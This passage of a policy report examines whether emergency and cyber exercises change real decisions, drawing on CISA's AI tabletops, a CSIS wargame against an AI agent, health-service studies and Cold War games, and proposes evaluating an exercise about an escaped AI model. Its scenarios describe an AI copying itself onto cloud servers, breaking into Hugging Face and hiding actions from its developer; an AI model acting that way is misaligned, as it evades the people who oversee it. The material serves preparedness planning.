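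Evidence that a recurring exercise improved a later response is harder to find. After GridEx in November 2015, the American electricity industry set up a scheme for companies to lend each other cybersecurity specialists in an emergency. The industry credited the scheme to both exercises and attacks abroad. The Ukrainian blackout came only a month after GridEx, so, as with Eligible Receiver and Solar Sunrise, we can't separate the effects of the exercise from those of the attack.

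### CISA's exercises for AI incidents

American cyber officials began to adapt this practice to AI in 2024. The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), CISA's partnership with companies, held its first AI exercise on 13 June, according to MeriTalk. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists the aims, which included finding out what companies and governments should tell one another and how companies would respond to an AI incident with several stages. CISA also published the first scenario, so other organisations can reuse it or criticise its assumptions.

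At the second exercise, AI companies and infrastructure operators tested a draft playbook for working together during an incident. CISA published the finished version, the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025), in January, seven months after the first exercise. This was much better follow-up than Alice or Cygnus received, probably because the organisers knew from the start which document their findings would go into. Testing the draft also gave companies a chance to object before it became official.

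Under the playbook, a company can voluntarily report an incident through an encrypted web form and alert its JCDC contact by email. CISA then sorts and analyses the report, and works with other partners if necessary. This could help a victim such as Hugging Face, which didn't know whose model had attacked it, because CISA could pass the details to several developers at once. But the playbook can't make a developer search its records or shut down a model.

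The organisers also had to decide what an AI incident is. Clayton Romans, a senior JCDC official, told CyberScoop that it could mean that an AI system itself is in jeopardy, or that another system created by an AI is under threat. This working definition fits some emergencies much better than others:

| Event | Does it fit? |
|---|---|
| A thief steals the Tern model from Larkfield | Yes, because the AI system is the target |
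| A hacker feeds false readings to the power company's AI agent | Yes |
| Tern breaks into a cloud customer's account | Not clearly. The customer has suffered an ordinary break-in, but nobody has attacked Tern and no AI created the account |
| The power company's agent cuts off a hospital by mistake | No, unless somebody has interfered with the agent |
| An agent hides what it is doing from its developer | Not clearly, since the agent itself may be working normally |

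The definition is reasonable for a cybersecurity agency, which can't deal with every mistake an AI system makes. It would be a poor trigger for a government-wide response, because it is least clear about the events that loss-of-control exercises prepare for. In the Hugging Face case, the victim plainly had an intrusion to report, but OpenAI might have argued that nobody had attacked its models. A government could close this gap by also asking for a report whenever an AI system takes serious action outside its operator's instructions or control, whether or not anyone has tampered with it.

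### Lawmakers against an AI opponent

On 21 July 2026, members of two US House committees played a cyber exercise against an AI agent. CSIS's *Red Kraken* is named after the agent, which CSIS had trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. The lawmakers played the American government in a crisis over Taiwan set in summer 2027. They had to protect the ports, railways and other networks that would carry American forces to the Pacific. Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* reports that they also had to decide how closely to work with private operators, and whether moving forces would deter China or make the crisis worse.

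Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets. Five were traditional, such as airports, and five involved newer weaknesses, including logistics software and prompt injection, in which an attacker tricks an AI system into following malicious instructions. A side won a target if it had three more tokens there than its opponent.

The lawmakers spread out their defences, and Red Kraken concentrated on West Coast ports, disrupting them for about three to five days. It then also attacked logistics software and shippers' IT providers. Finally, it corrupted the data that planners used to schedule cargo. RAND's writers had used almost the same idea in 1995, when bad data ruined their fictional deployment plan. They had also considered a Taiwan crisis but thought it would suit a second exercise better.

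CSIS concluded that an adaptive attacker moves towards whatever the defender has left exposed. That conclusion is plausible, but it follows largely from the rules of the game. Suppose both sides have 20 tokens and the defenders put two on each target. An attacker who sees this needs five tokens to win a target and can therefore win four. If the defenders instead put ten tokens on each of two targets, the attacker needs only three for each of the others and can win six. With these numbers, the defenders can't protect every target, however they place their tokens. The exercise was a good way to make lawmakers feel that constraint, but it couldn't show how exposed American ports are.

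CSIS also writes that the game demonstrated how effectively a trained agent can mimic Beijing. The attack on the ports resembled the work of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that American officials say has prepared to disrupt infrastructure in a crisis. But CSIS had trained the agent on past Chinese operations, so some resemblance was to be expected. A better test would train the agent only on operations before, say, 2023 and check whether it could predict later ones.

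The lawmakers' conclusions went beyond the game, which was about American transport networks. Michael McCaul, who led the players, said afterwards that Taiwan was badly prepared and that the United States might include cyber weapons in its military sales, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026). These views may be sensible, but the game is weak evidence for them, and McCaul had also attended many briefings on AI and China that may have shaped them.

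OpenAI announced on the same day that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The lawmakers had practised against a foreign government that used AI as a weapon, much as criminals did in the FlowGPT exercises, but no government or criminal had directed the real attack. Another exercise that autumn returned to Taiwan, and its organisers warned that Washington should prepare for attacks that disrupt civilian services without starting a war (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Recent Taiwan simulation highlights US cyberdefense gaps against China, experts warn*). Officials need to rehearse for hostile states, but such exercises won't teach them what to do when the AI's own developer didn't expect the attack either.

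### What carries over to an escaped AI

Contact lists are the easiest thing to borrow from cyber exercises, because officials need the same phone numbers whether a person or an AI broke into a server. For Tern, the list should include the night staff at Larkfield and at the large cloud companies, and the office that can make legal requests abroad. Somebody should keep it on paper and occasionally ring a few of the numbers at night.

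The authority to disconnect a system also matters in both kinds of emergency. In May 2021, an employee of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel along the American east coast, found a ransom note on a company computer shortly before 5 am. A control-room supervisor ordered a shutdown without needing the chief executive's permission, and staff had closed the whole pipeline by 6.10 am. It stayed closed for days and many petrol stations ran dry, so an exercise should make players deal with the results of a shutdown as well as order one. An AI developer could give its night staff similar authority to stop a test, then rehearse using it on an alert that might be a false alarm.

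Governments can also use existing arrangements for sharing information with companies, provided the law supports them. CSIS wants Congress to renew the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act for the long term instead of repeatedly passing short extensions. The act protects companies from some lawsuits when they share details of threats. If a cloud company's lawyer isn't sure the protection will last another month, they may tell engineers not to share anything. In an AI incident, investigators would also want to know what task the developer had given the agent and what the agent had done since. Developers may regard those records as trade secrets, so the playbook should say in advance who can see them.

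Knowledge of the attacker carries over much less well. Cyber defenders have studied groups such as Volt Typhoon for years, but they have no such record for an escaped AI. Sanctions or criminal charges, which may discourage a hacker, would not deter a program that is still working to finish a test.

Cyber defenders also have repairs they know will work. Microsoft had released a fix for the weakness two months before WannaCry exploited it, although many hospitals hadn't installed it. Ukrainian engineers could restore power by going to a substation and closing a breaker. Wiping a server would remove the copy of Tern on it, but nobody has practised finding every copy or can reliably confirm that none is left. Players may assume that the usual repair is enough unless the control cell makes them explain how they would know.

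Ownership may cause the most trouble. After an ordinary attack, the victim usually owns the damaged computers and wants the intruder gone. A copy of Tern would be Larkfield's model, running on a cloud company's server in an account a customer pays for, possibly in another country. Any of the three might be able to stop it, but each might wait for someone else to accept the legal risk. The Tern writers could test this with a run in which the customer has noticed the copy, found it useful and refuses to let anyone delete it.

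## Whether exercises change real decisions

Ministers could leave the Tern exercise feeling much better prepared, and their government might still handle a real escape no better than before. An exercise can have four kinds of effect, and each needs different evidence:

| Effect | Example from the Tern exercise | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Players feel better prepared | A minister says the day was useful | Ratings from all the players, before and after |
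| Players' beliefs change | The minister now thinks it is a mistake to switch a server off too early | Private judgements before play, after it and months later, compared with those of people who only read the briefing |
| Their organisation changes a plan or budget | The justice ministry gives one office the job of making legal requests abroad | Dated documents showing what officials had planned before the exercise, and a comparison with similar organisations that didn't hold one |
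| Their response to a real event improves | Somebody makes a valid request within hours | Times and results from a real incident, for organisations that had exercised and others that hadn't |

Exercises can affect what participants feel, what they learn and what they do afterwards, but these effects don't always occur together. Participants may change nothing after an exercise they enjoyed, and may still make practical corrections, such as updating the telephone list, after one they hated. Most research covers what participants felt and learned, because feedback forms are easy to collect and real emergencies are rare.

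### Reviews of emergency exercises

Health services have studied their exercises more than most organisations have. *What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?* (Skryabina, Reedy and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 86 studies, 65 of them American. Participants generally knew more about emergency procedures afterwards and felt more confident. Only a few studies looked for lasting effects on people's work or on the response to a real emergency, so it wasn't clear whether the gains persisted.

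Later reviews have not filled that gap. Pek, Quah and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Simulation in Full-Scale Exercises for Response to Disasters*, found 20 studies of exercises in which several emergency services sent out people and equipment. None was a controlled trial. Fifteen measured learning and seven asked participants for their reactions, but only one followed responders into a real event, a school shooting in Colorado six months after the exercise.

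Researchers rarely test the effects of tabletop exercises either. *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness* (Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues, 2026) found 13 studies, including one randomised trial. Ten measured reactions and ten learning, but only two examined people's later behaviour and three looked at wider results. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies, ten of which described a single exercise. Many relied partly on the reflections of the people who had designed the exercise.

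Participants usually rate exercises favorably. *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* reports that more than 85% of respondents in the Cook Islands and Mongolia felt better prepared for a future emergency. They may have been right, but participants also have a reason to be polite to their hosts after a day-long exercise. In *Influenza outbreak management tabletop exercise for congregate living settings*, participants said they were more ready to identify outbreaks and give antiviral drugs, but the researchers did not check whether they later did either differently.

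*Effective Educational Programs for Disaster Preparedness and Management* provides some evidence that lectures improve preparedness more when teachers combine them with tabletop exercises. In *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness*, countries that had exercised together reported that this improved their response to the 2009 influenza pandemic, but participants gave the exercises their lowest ratings for identifying important gaps. That is less encouraging for the Tern organisers, who want to find unknown problems.

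Evidence about changed plans is also weak. *Learning From Simulating Mass Casualty Events* (Ledbury, Glasgow and Tallach, 2022) reviewed 22 papers, none of which was a randomised trial. Thirteen of them (59%) reported actions that organisers had taken or intended to take. This measure is generous because it would count Exercise Alice, which produced a list of 12 actions that nobody was responsible for. Ledbury and colleagues suspect that organisers often treat the exercise as the end of the job because preparing it takes so much work.

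### The Manchester Arena attack

On 22 May 2017, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at Manchester Arena, and another 116 needed medical treatment. The region's health services had held two exercises two months earlier. Exercise Elsa was a tabletop exercise for 108 people, mainly commanders, with about 400 simulated casualties. A week later, in Socrates, staff worked in real time on 187 simulated casualties from a bombing and shooting at Manchester airport. Both exercises used a new plan for dividing casualties among hospitals.

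Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, surveyed 86 health workers who had responded to terrorist attacks in 2017, 79 of them in Manchester. The 36 who had taken part in an emergency exercise rated their training higher on average than the other 50 did (3.61 and 3.06). But the two groups rated their own performance in the response about equally (4.06 and 3.94), and they gave similar answers about whether their roles had been clear and how well their organisations had coordinated.

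Interviews with 21 responders provide better evidence of an effect, because some responders named a decision that the exercise had changed. One had learned to keep operating theatre space free for patients with head injuries, and did so on the night. Staff had also fixed a problem with blood supplies that an exercise had revealed. Managers were still refining the casualty plan when the bomb went off, and one responder said they would not have used it without the confidence they gained from Socrates.

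The survey comparison could easily have missed a real benefit. People who had taken part in an exercise worked alongside people who hadn't and could tell them what to do, so both groups may have performed better. Both groups also used the new casualty plan, which might have worked just as well if managers had sent it to every hospital without running an exercise. The study can't separate the plan's effect from the effect of practising it.

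The study may also exaggerate the benefit. Staff who volunteer for exercises and answer surveys may be unusually keen. The attack came while the exercises were fresh in people's minds, and one responder called the casualty numbers very similar to those in the exercises. Another doubted that the training would have worked as well after six months. The findings consist mostly of people's own accounts, collected about three to seven months after the attack, although Skryabina and colleagues call them "strong objective evidence".

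The police's own preparations were less effective. The public inquiry into the attack found that earlier exercises had shown that one duty officer would have too much to do in such an emergency. On the night of the attack, the duty officer was overwhelmed.

### Scenarios and experts' judgement

Business researchers have tested more directly whether scenarios change experts' minds. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) describes three studies with people planning American ports, roads and railways. In two of the studies, experts first said whether an agency should make each of 15 or 16 investments, and how confident they were. Each expert then read one scenario about the next 30 years, discussed it with others who had read it, and judged the investments again. Later that day, everyone heard about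 all the scenarios and judged the investments a final time.

Between the first and last questionnaires, experts changed 55% of 343 judgements in one study and 69% of 285 in the other. These figures include changes in confidence as well as switches between yes and no. Average confidence in the second study barely changed, from 81.1% to 81.4%.

No control group answered twice without using a scenario. In the second study, each expert chose yes or no and one of seven confidence levels, giving 14 possible answers. Many people would probably have picked a slightly different answer on another day, so we can't credit the scenarios with all the changes.

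The direction of the changes is more informative. Experts in the second study who changed their minds after using one scenario tended to move in the direction it suggested. When their group had voted an investment useful in its scenario, 39 of 62 changes favoured the investment, and when the group had voted it wasteful, 48 of 70 went against it. The researchers had assigned the scenarios at random within each type of organisation, so the experts are unlikely to have just received scenarios they already agreed with. But the same people cast the votes and filled in the questionnaires, so a persuasive speaker could have influenced both.

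Experts who started out certain changed 37% of their judgements after one scenario, compared with 71% for the whole group. This may be partly because someone who already supports an investment with complete certainty can't become more favourable.

In the third study, 27 experts chose how to fund 13 kinds of infrastructure. After they saw several scenarios, the share of choices that committed money to specific projects fell from 65% to 50%, while the share for one of the more flexible options rose from 12% to 23%. This is encouraging for organisers who want officials to prepare for more than one future. However, the statistical test treated the 351 pairs of answers as independent even though each expert gave 13 of them, so the result is probably less certain than the test indicates.

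Earlier experiments with students had conflicting results on confidence. Phadnis and colleagues recount that business students gave wider ranges for their forecasts after using scenarios, which suggests they had become less sure. Psychology undergraduates instead became more confident than a control group. Tetlock's specialists assigned probabilities that added up to more than 100% after scenario exercises. A designer therefore can't assume that scenarios will correct overconfidence.

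The main lesson for Tern is that the choice of version could influence policy. Ministers who play only the version in which a copy escapes may come to favour early shutdowns, while those who play only the false alarm may distrust them. If organisers want to change ministers' minds for good reasons, they should record ministers' judgements after each version and again once they have played every version.

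### The SIGMA games and Vietnam

Between 1962 and 1967, the Pentagon ran a series of wargames called SIGMA about a growing war in Vietnam. Each took almost 1,000 hours of work to design and run. The players were unusually senior, including General Curtis LeMay and McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser. *SIGMA II-64 Memorandum from W.Y. Smith to Bundy* suggests mid-September for one of the 1964 games, in which Bundy agreed to take part.

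*The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) describes war games in which the American team repeatedly tried and failed to bomb North Vietnam into giving up. The games pointed to a long war that would cause political trouble at home and abroad. According to the Hoover Institution, they also suggested that the United States might need as many as 500,000 troops, roughly the number it had sent by the end of 1967.

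Two players, CIA director John McCone and senior diplomat George Ball, recorded that the games had reduced their confidence in bombing. In 1964, Ball asked the secretary of state why the government was considering air attacks that a recent game had shown to be ineffective. The games therefore changed beliefs, and Ball used one in a real policy argument, although he had already warned President Kennedy in 1961 against sending troops.

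The warning didn't change the policy. Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that the results got past Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, to President Johnson. McNamara, Bundy and LeMay all rejected the games. One complaint was that the games gave too little weight to air power, and McNamara thought they put human emotions ahead of rational calculations of damage.

The critics' complaint was fair in principle, because an umpire who underrated bombing could have produced the same result every time. The war later made the complaint look much weaker, but officials in 1964 couldn't have known that. They could have asked how effective bombing would have to be to change the outcome, then replayed the game with that assumption.

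Johnson might also have heard the warning and gone ahead anyway. At a Hoover event in 2024, the historian Mark Moyar argued that Johnson expected the war to be awful but thought losing South Vietnam would be worse. Games about bombing could not have settled which was worse. Officials also disregarded evidence that didn't come from games. RAND had interviewed nearly 150 captured Viet Cong fighters and some defectors, and concluded that the enemy was highly motivated.

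Publicity might get a warning past hostile advisers, but it doesn't guarantee action. Schneider and Ganz point out that recent war games about Taiwan have received so much press coverage that the White House could hardly miss them. In 2024, they judged that these games had still not led the United States to build up its munitions stocks.

### Proud Prophet and nuclear strategy

Proud Prophet, a secret Pentagon wargame held in June 1983, has a reputation for changing real decisions. In a 2012 book, the political scientist Paul Bracken described how limited nuclear strikes in the game led to all-out war with the Soviet Union. He argues that the result shocked officials into abandoning several ideas about fighting a limited nuclear war.

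It is plausible that the game affected strategy, but very little public evidence could confirm it. The defence department has released the after-action report, but War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, describes it as heavily redacted. To establish this effect, historians would need war plans from before and after the game, and preferably a memo in which somebody gave the game as the reason for a change. American war plans continued to include options for limited nuclear strikes, which suggests that strategy did not change completely.

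President Reagan may not have needed the game to persuade him. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War* calls him one of the most nuclear-averse presidents of the Cold War, and describes his first full briefing on the war plans, in February 1982. That April, 14 months before Proud Prophet, he said in a radio address that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. In October 1983 he watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it depressed him. Any softening of American policy after 1983 therefore has several possible causes.

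Proud Prophet may still have influenced defence officials who didn't share Reagan's views, but it isn't proof that a frightening exercise can change a government's strategy.

### Hurricane Pam and Hurricane Katrina

In July 2004, FEMA paid for a five-day exercise in Louisiana in which a fictional Hurricane Pam flooded New Orleans and killed more than 60,000 people. Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months later, and the government's poor response made Pam a famous example of an ignored warning.

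Pam did change some plans, though. Its organisers had asked officials to write parts of a response plan during the exercise, not just discuss what they would do, and the officials made progress on search and rescue and medical care. In the real flood, rescuers took people to dry collection points, an idea officials had worked on during Pam. Doctors also used some of the medical planning.

But the government hadn't finished the plan. A lack of money delayed follow-up workshops, and officials hadn't decided how to transport everyone without a car. Many people whom rescuers left at collection points then waited far too long for buses. Transport was also one of the hardest parts of the plan, since it needed vehicles and drivers from outside the city. Officials might have struggled with it even with a complete plan, so the finished parts may not have gone better just because they were finished.

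Evacuation by car went much better, with about a million people leaving the region before the storm. Pam probably had little to do with that, because Louisiana had revised its road plans after traffic jammed badly when people fled Hurricane Ivan in September 2004. As with Eligible Receiver, a real event followed soon after the exercise, so it is hard to tell which of them led to a change.

### What AI exercises have changed so far

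The clearest documented result of an AI exercise is CISA's playbook, which participants tested in draft. This is good evidence that the exercise contributed to a plan, but not that any company has since handled an incident better.

Other organisers have mostly published what players said and how many times they played. RAND describes the purpose of its simulations without naming a law, budget or company procedure that changed as a result. The Institute for Security and Technology planned to use its loss-of-control exercise in the next phase of a research project. That is a reasonable use for an exploratory session, but it still leaves officials without the plan that one attendee complained was missing.

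There is some evidence that exercises change beliefs. Adler took part in an AI Futures Project session and, according to the title of his account, it changed how he thinks about AI risk. The facilitators of *Intelligence Rising* also became more worried about a race between countries. These reports come from people with an unusual interest in the subject, so they don't show how a typical official would react.

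In 2024, Gruetzemacher and colleagues wrote that a separate evaluation of the game's effect on participants was forthcoming. They also noticed that new players knew more about AI risks than earlier ones. An evaluation needs to allow for this, because people who played in 2022 and answered questions again in 2024 had also lived through the release of ChatGPT, and their views might have changed just as much without the game.

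The public record may also miss real effects. Officials seldom write down that an exercise persuaded them, and a company may not announce that it has changed who can shut down a test. Researchers could learn more from what happened after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. They could ask for that week's call logs and emails from officials who had played a rogue-agent exercise and from colleagues in similar jobs who hadn't. If the players had contacted the right companies sooner, that would be much better evidence than positive feedback forms. However, keen officials might have been more likely both to join an exercise and to act quickly.

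### How an exercise can do harm

An exercise can make people more confident without making them more capable. In the health studies, confidence often rises, but few researchers have checked whether the increase is justified. The Tern organisers could test this by asking ministers, before and after the exercise, how long it would take to reach somebody at the foreign cloud company who can preserve a server. If the ministers' estimate falls from an hour to 20 minutes, but a real call that night takes five hours, the exercise has made their judgement worse.

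Discussion exercises are particularly likely to have this problem, because players can complete difficult tasks just by saying they have done them. Ledbury and colleagues give the example of staff who only pretend to fetch a key or turn on a decontamination tent's water. In a real emergency, they may not know where the key is or how to turn on the water.

People can also learn a response that doesn't fit the next emergency. A Manchester responder panicked at first, then found an action card and "fell into training mode". The training was very useful because it suited the attack. Britain's influenza planners had also prepared carefully, but for a disease they didn't expect anyone to stop. Ministers who have rehearsed telephoning three cloud companies might waste the first day on those calls when an agent is running on household devices. Rehearsing a second version, in which the usual calls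 achieve nothing, would help them.

Finally, an exercise can become a substitute for more expensive work. A government can hold a tabletop for the cost of a room and some staff time, then take comfort from it, as Hancock did from the board set up after Cygnus. An auditor can check for this by looking in the next budget for the items that players asked for. If the government has paid for another exercise but none of the items, the auditor should object.

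We don't know how common these harms are. The cases show how they could happen, but an organisation that neglected its laboratories or telephone lists might have done so even without an exercise.

### What makes action likelier

Organisers often recommend inviting senior people and giving every action an owner and a deadline. These are sensible measures, but the evidence for them comes from a few well-known cases:

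| Measure | Evidence in favour | Reason for doubt | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-makers take part | McCone and Ball used what they learned from SIGMA in their arguments | Bundy and LeMay also took part, and rejected the results | Weak and mixed |
| Every action has a named owner | Nobody owned Alice's actions, and some remained unfinished | Two departments were in charge of the work after Cygnus, which still stalled | Weak, but the reasoning is strong |
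| Every action has a date | An auditor can see when work is late | The board set up after Cygnus missed its deadline | Very weak |
| Players work on a plan that officials are already writing | CISA published its playbook, and Manchester's hospitals used their new casualty plan | Officials wanted both plans anyway | Weak, but the cases agree |
| Organisers test the same problem again | A second test can show whether a repair works | GridEx kept producing calls for better emergency communications | Very weak |

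The Tern organisers should probably use all five, since none takes many resources. If they can manage only one, they should have ministers work on a draft procedure for preserving a foreign server. The justice ministry would then have a draft to correct and sign by the end of the day, whereas after a general finding that coordination needs to improve, an official would first have to work out what to write.

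An action that needs money should have a second owner who controls the budget. The justice ministry's head of international cooperation can name an office and a deputy without much help, but can't hire night staff if the finance ministry refuses to pay for them. The second owner should have to either approve the spending or give a written reason for refusing.

### An evaluation that could detect an effect

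A government can test whether an exercise changes decisions by comparing hospitals, utilities and local emergency offices that have played it with others that haven't. It can't do this with ministers, because it has only one cabinet. Suppose it recruits 48 of these organizations and randomly chooses 24 to play a short version of the Tern exercise this spring. The other 24 play a year later. All 48 get the same written briefing at the start, so that any difference between the groups comes from playing the exercise and not from the facts in it.

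Six months later, before the second group has played, an evaluator calls every organisation one evening. The organisations have agreed to be tested but don't know when. The evaluator plays a cloud company that has found suspicious traffic from one of the organisation's accounts, and asks for someone who can authorise the company to preserve the server. An organisation passes if the right person calls back within an hour. Whoever marks the results shouldn't know which organisations have already played.

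If 30% of the waiting organisations pass and the exercise raises that to 70%, a trial of this size has about an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the exercise raises the pass rate only to 40%, the government would need about 356 organisations in each group to have the same chance. A small trial that finds no significant difference could therefore have missed a worthwhile improvement.

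The lottery should assign whole organisations, not individual staff. Otherwise, people who have played will help colleagues who haven't, as they did in Manchester, and the comparison will understate the benefit. The evaluators should also collect each organisation's emergency plan and budget before the exercise and a year later, so they can see whether the organisations that passed had changed a plan or just happened to have a good person on duty.

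For ministers, the organisers could randomise which problems the exercise covers instead of which people take part. Before writing the injects, they would list 30 gaps in the government's preparations, such as the missing office for legal requests and the lack of a contact at each cloud company. They would build the exercise around 15 of these, chosen by lot. A year later, an auditor who doesn't know which gaps came up in the exercise would check which of the 30 had been closed by officials.

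Suppose officials have closed nine of the 15 gaps that ministers faced and three of the other 15. If the exercise made no difference to which gaps officials closed, the lottery would produce a result at least this favourable to it only about 3% of the time. Officials might have neglected the other gaps to work on the ones ministers faced, so the auditor should also check whether officials closed more gaps in total than in the previous year. If any of the 30 gaps is obviously dangerous, somebody should take it out of the lottery and fix it at once.
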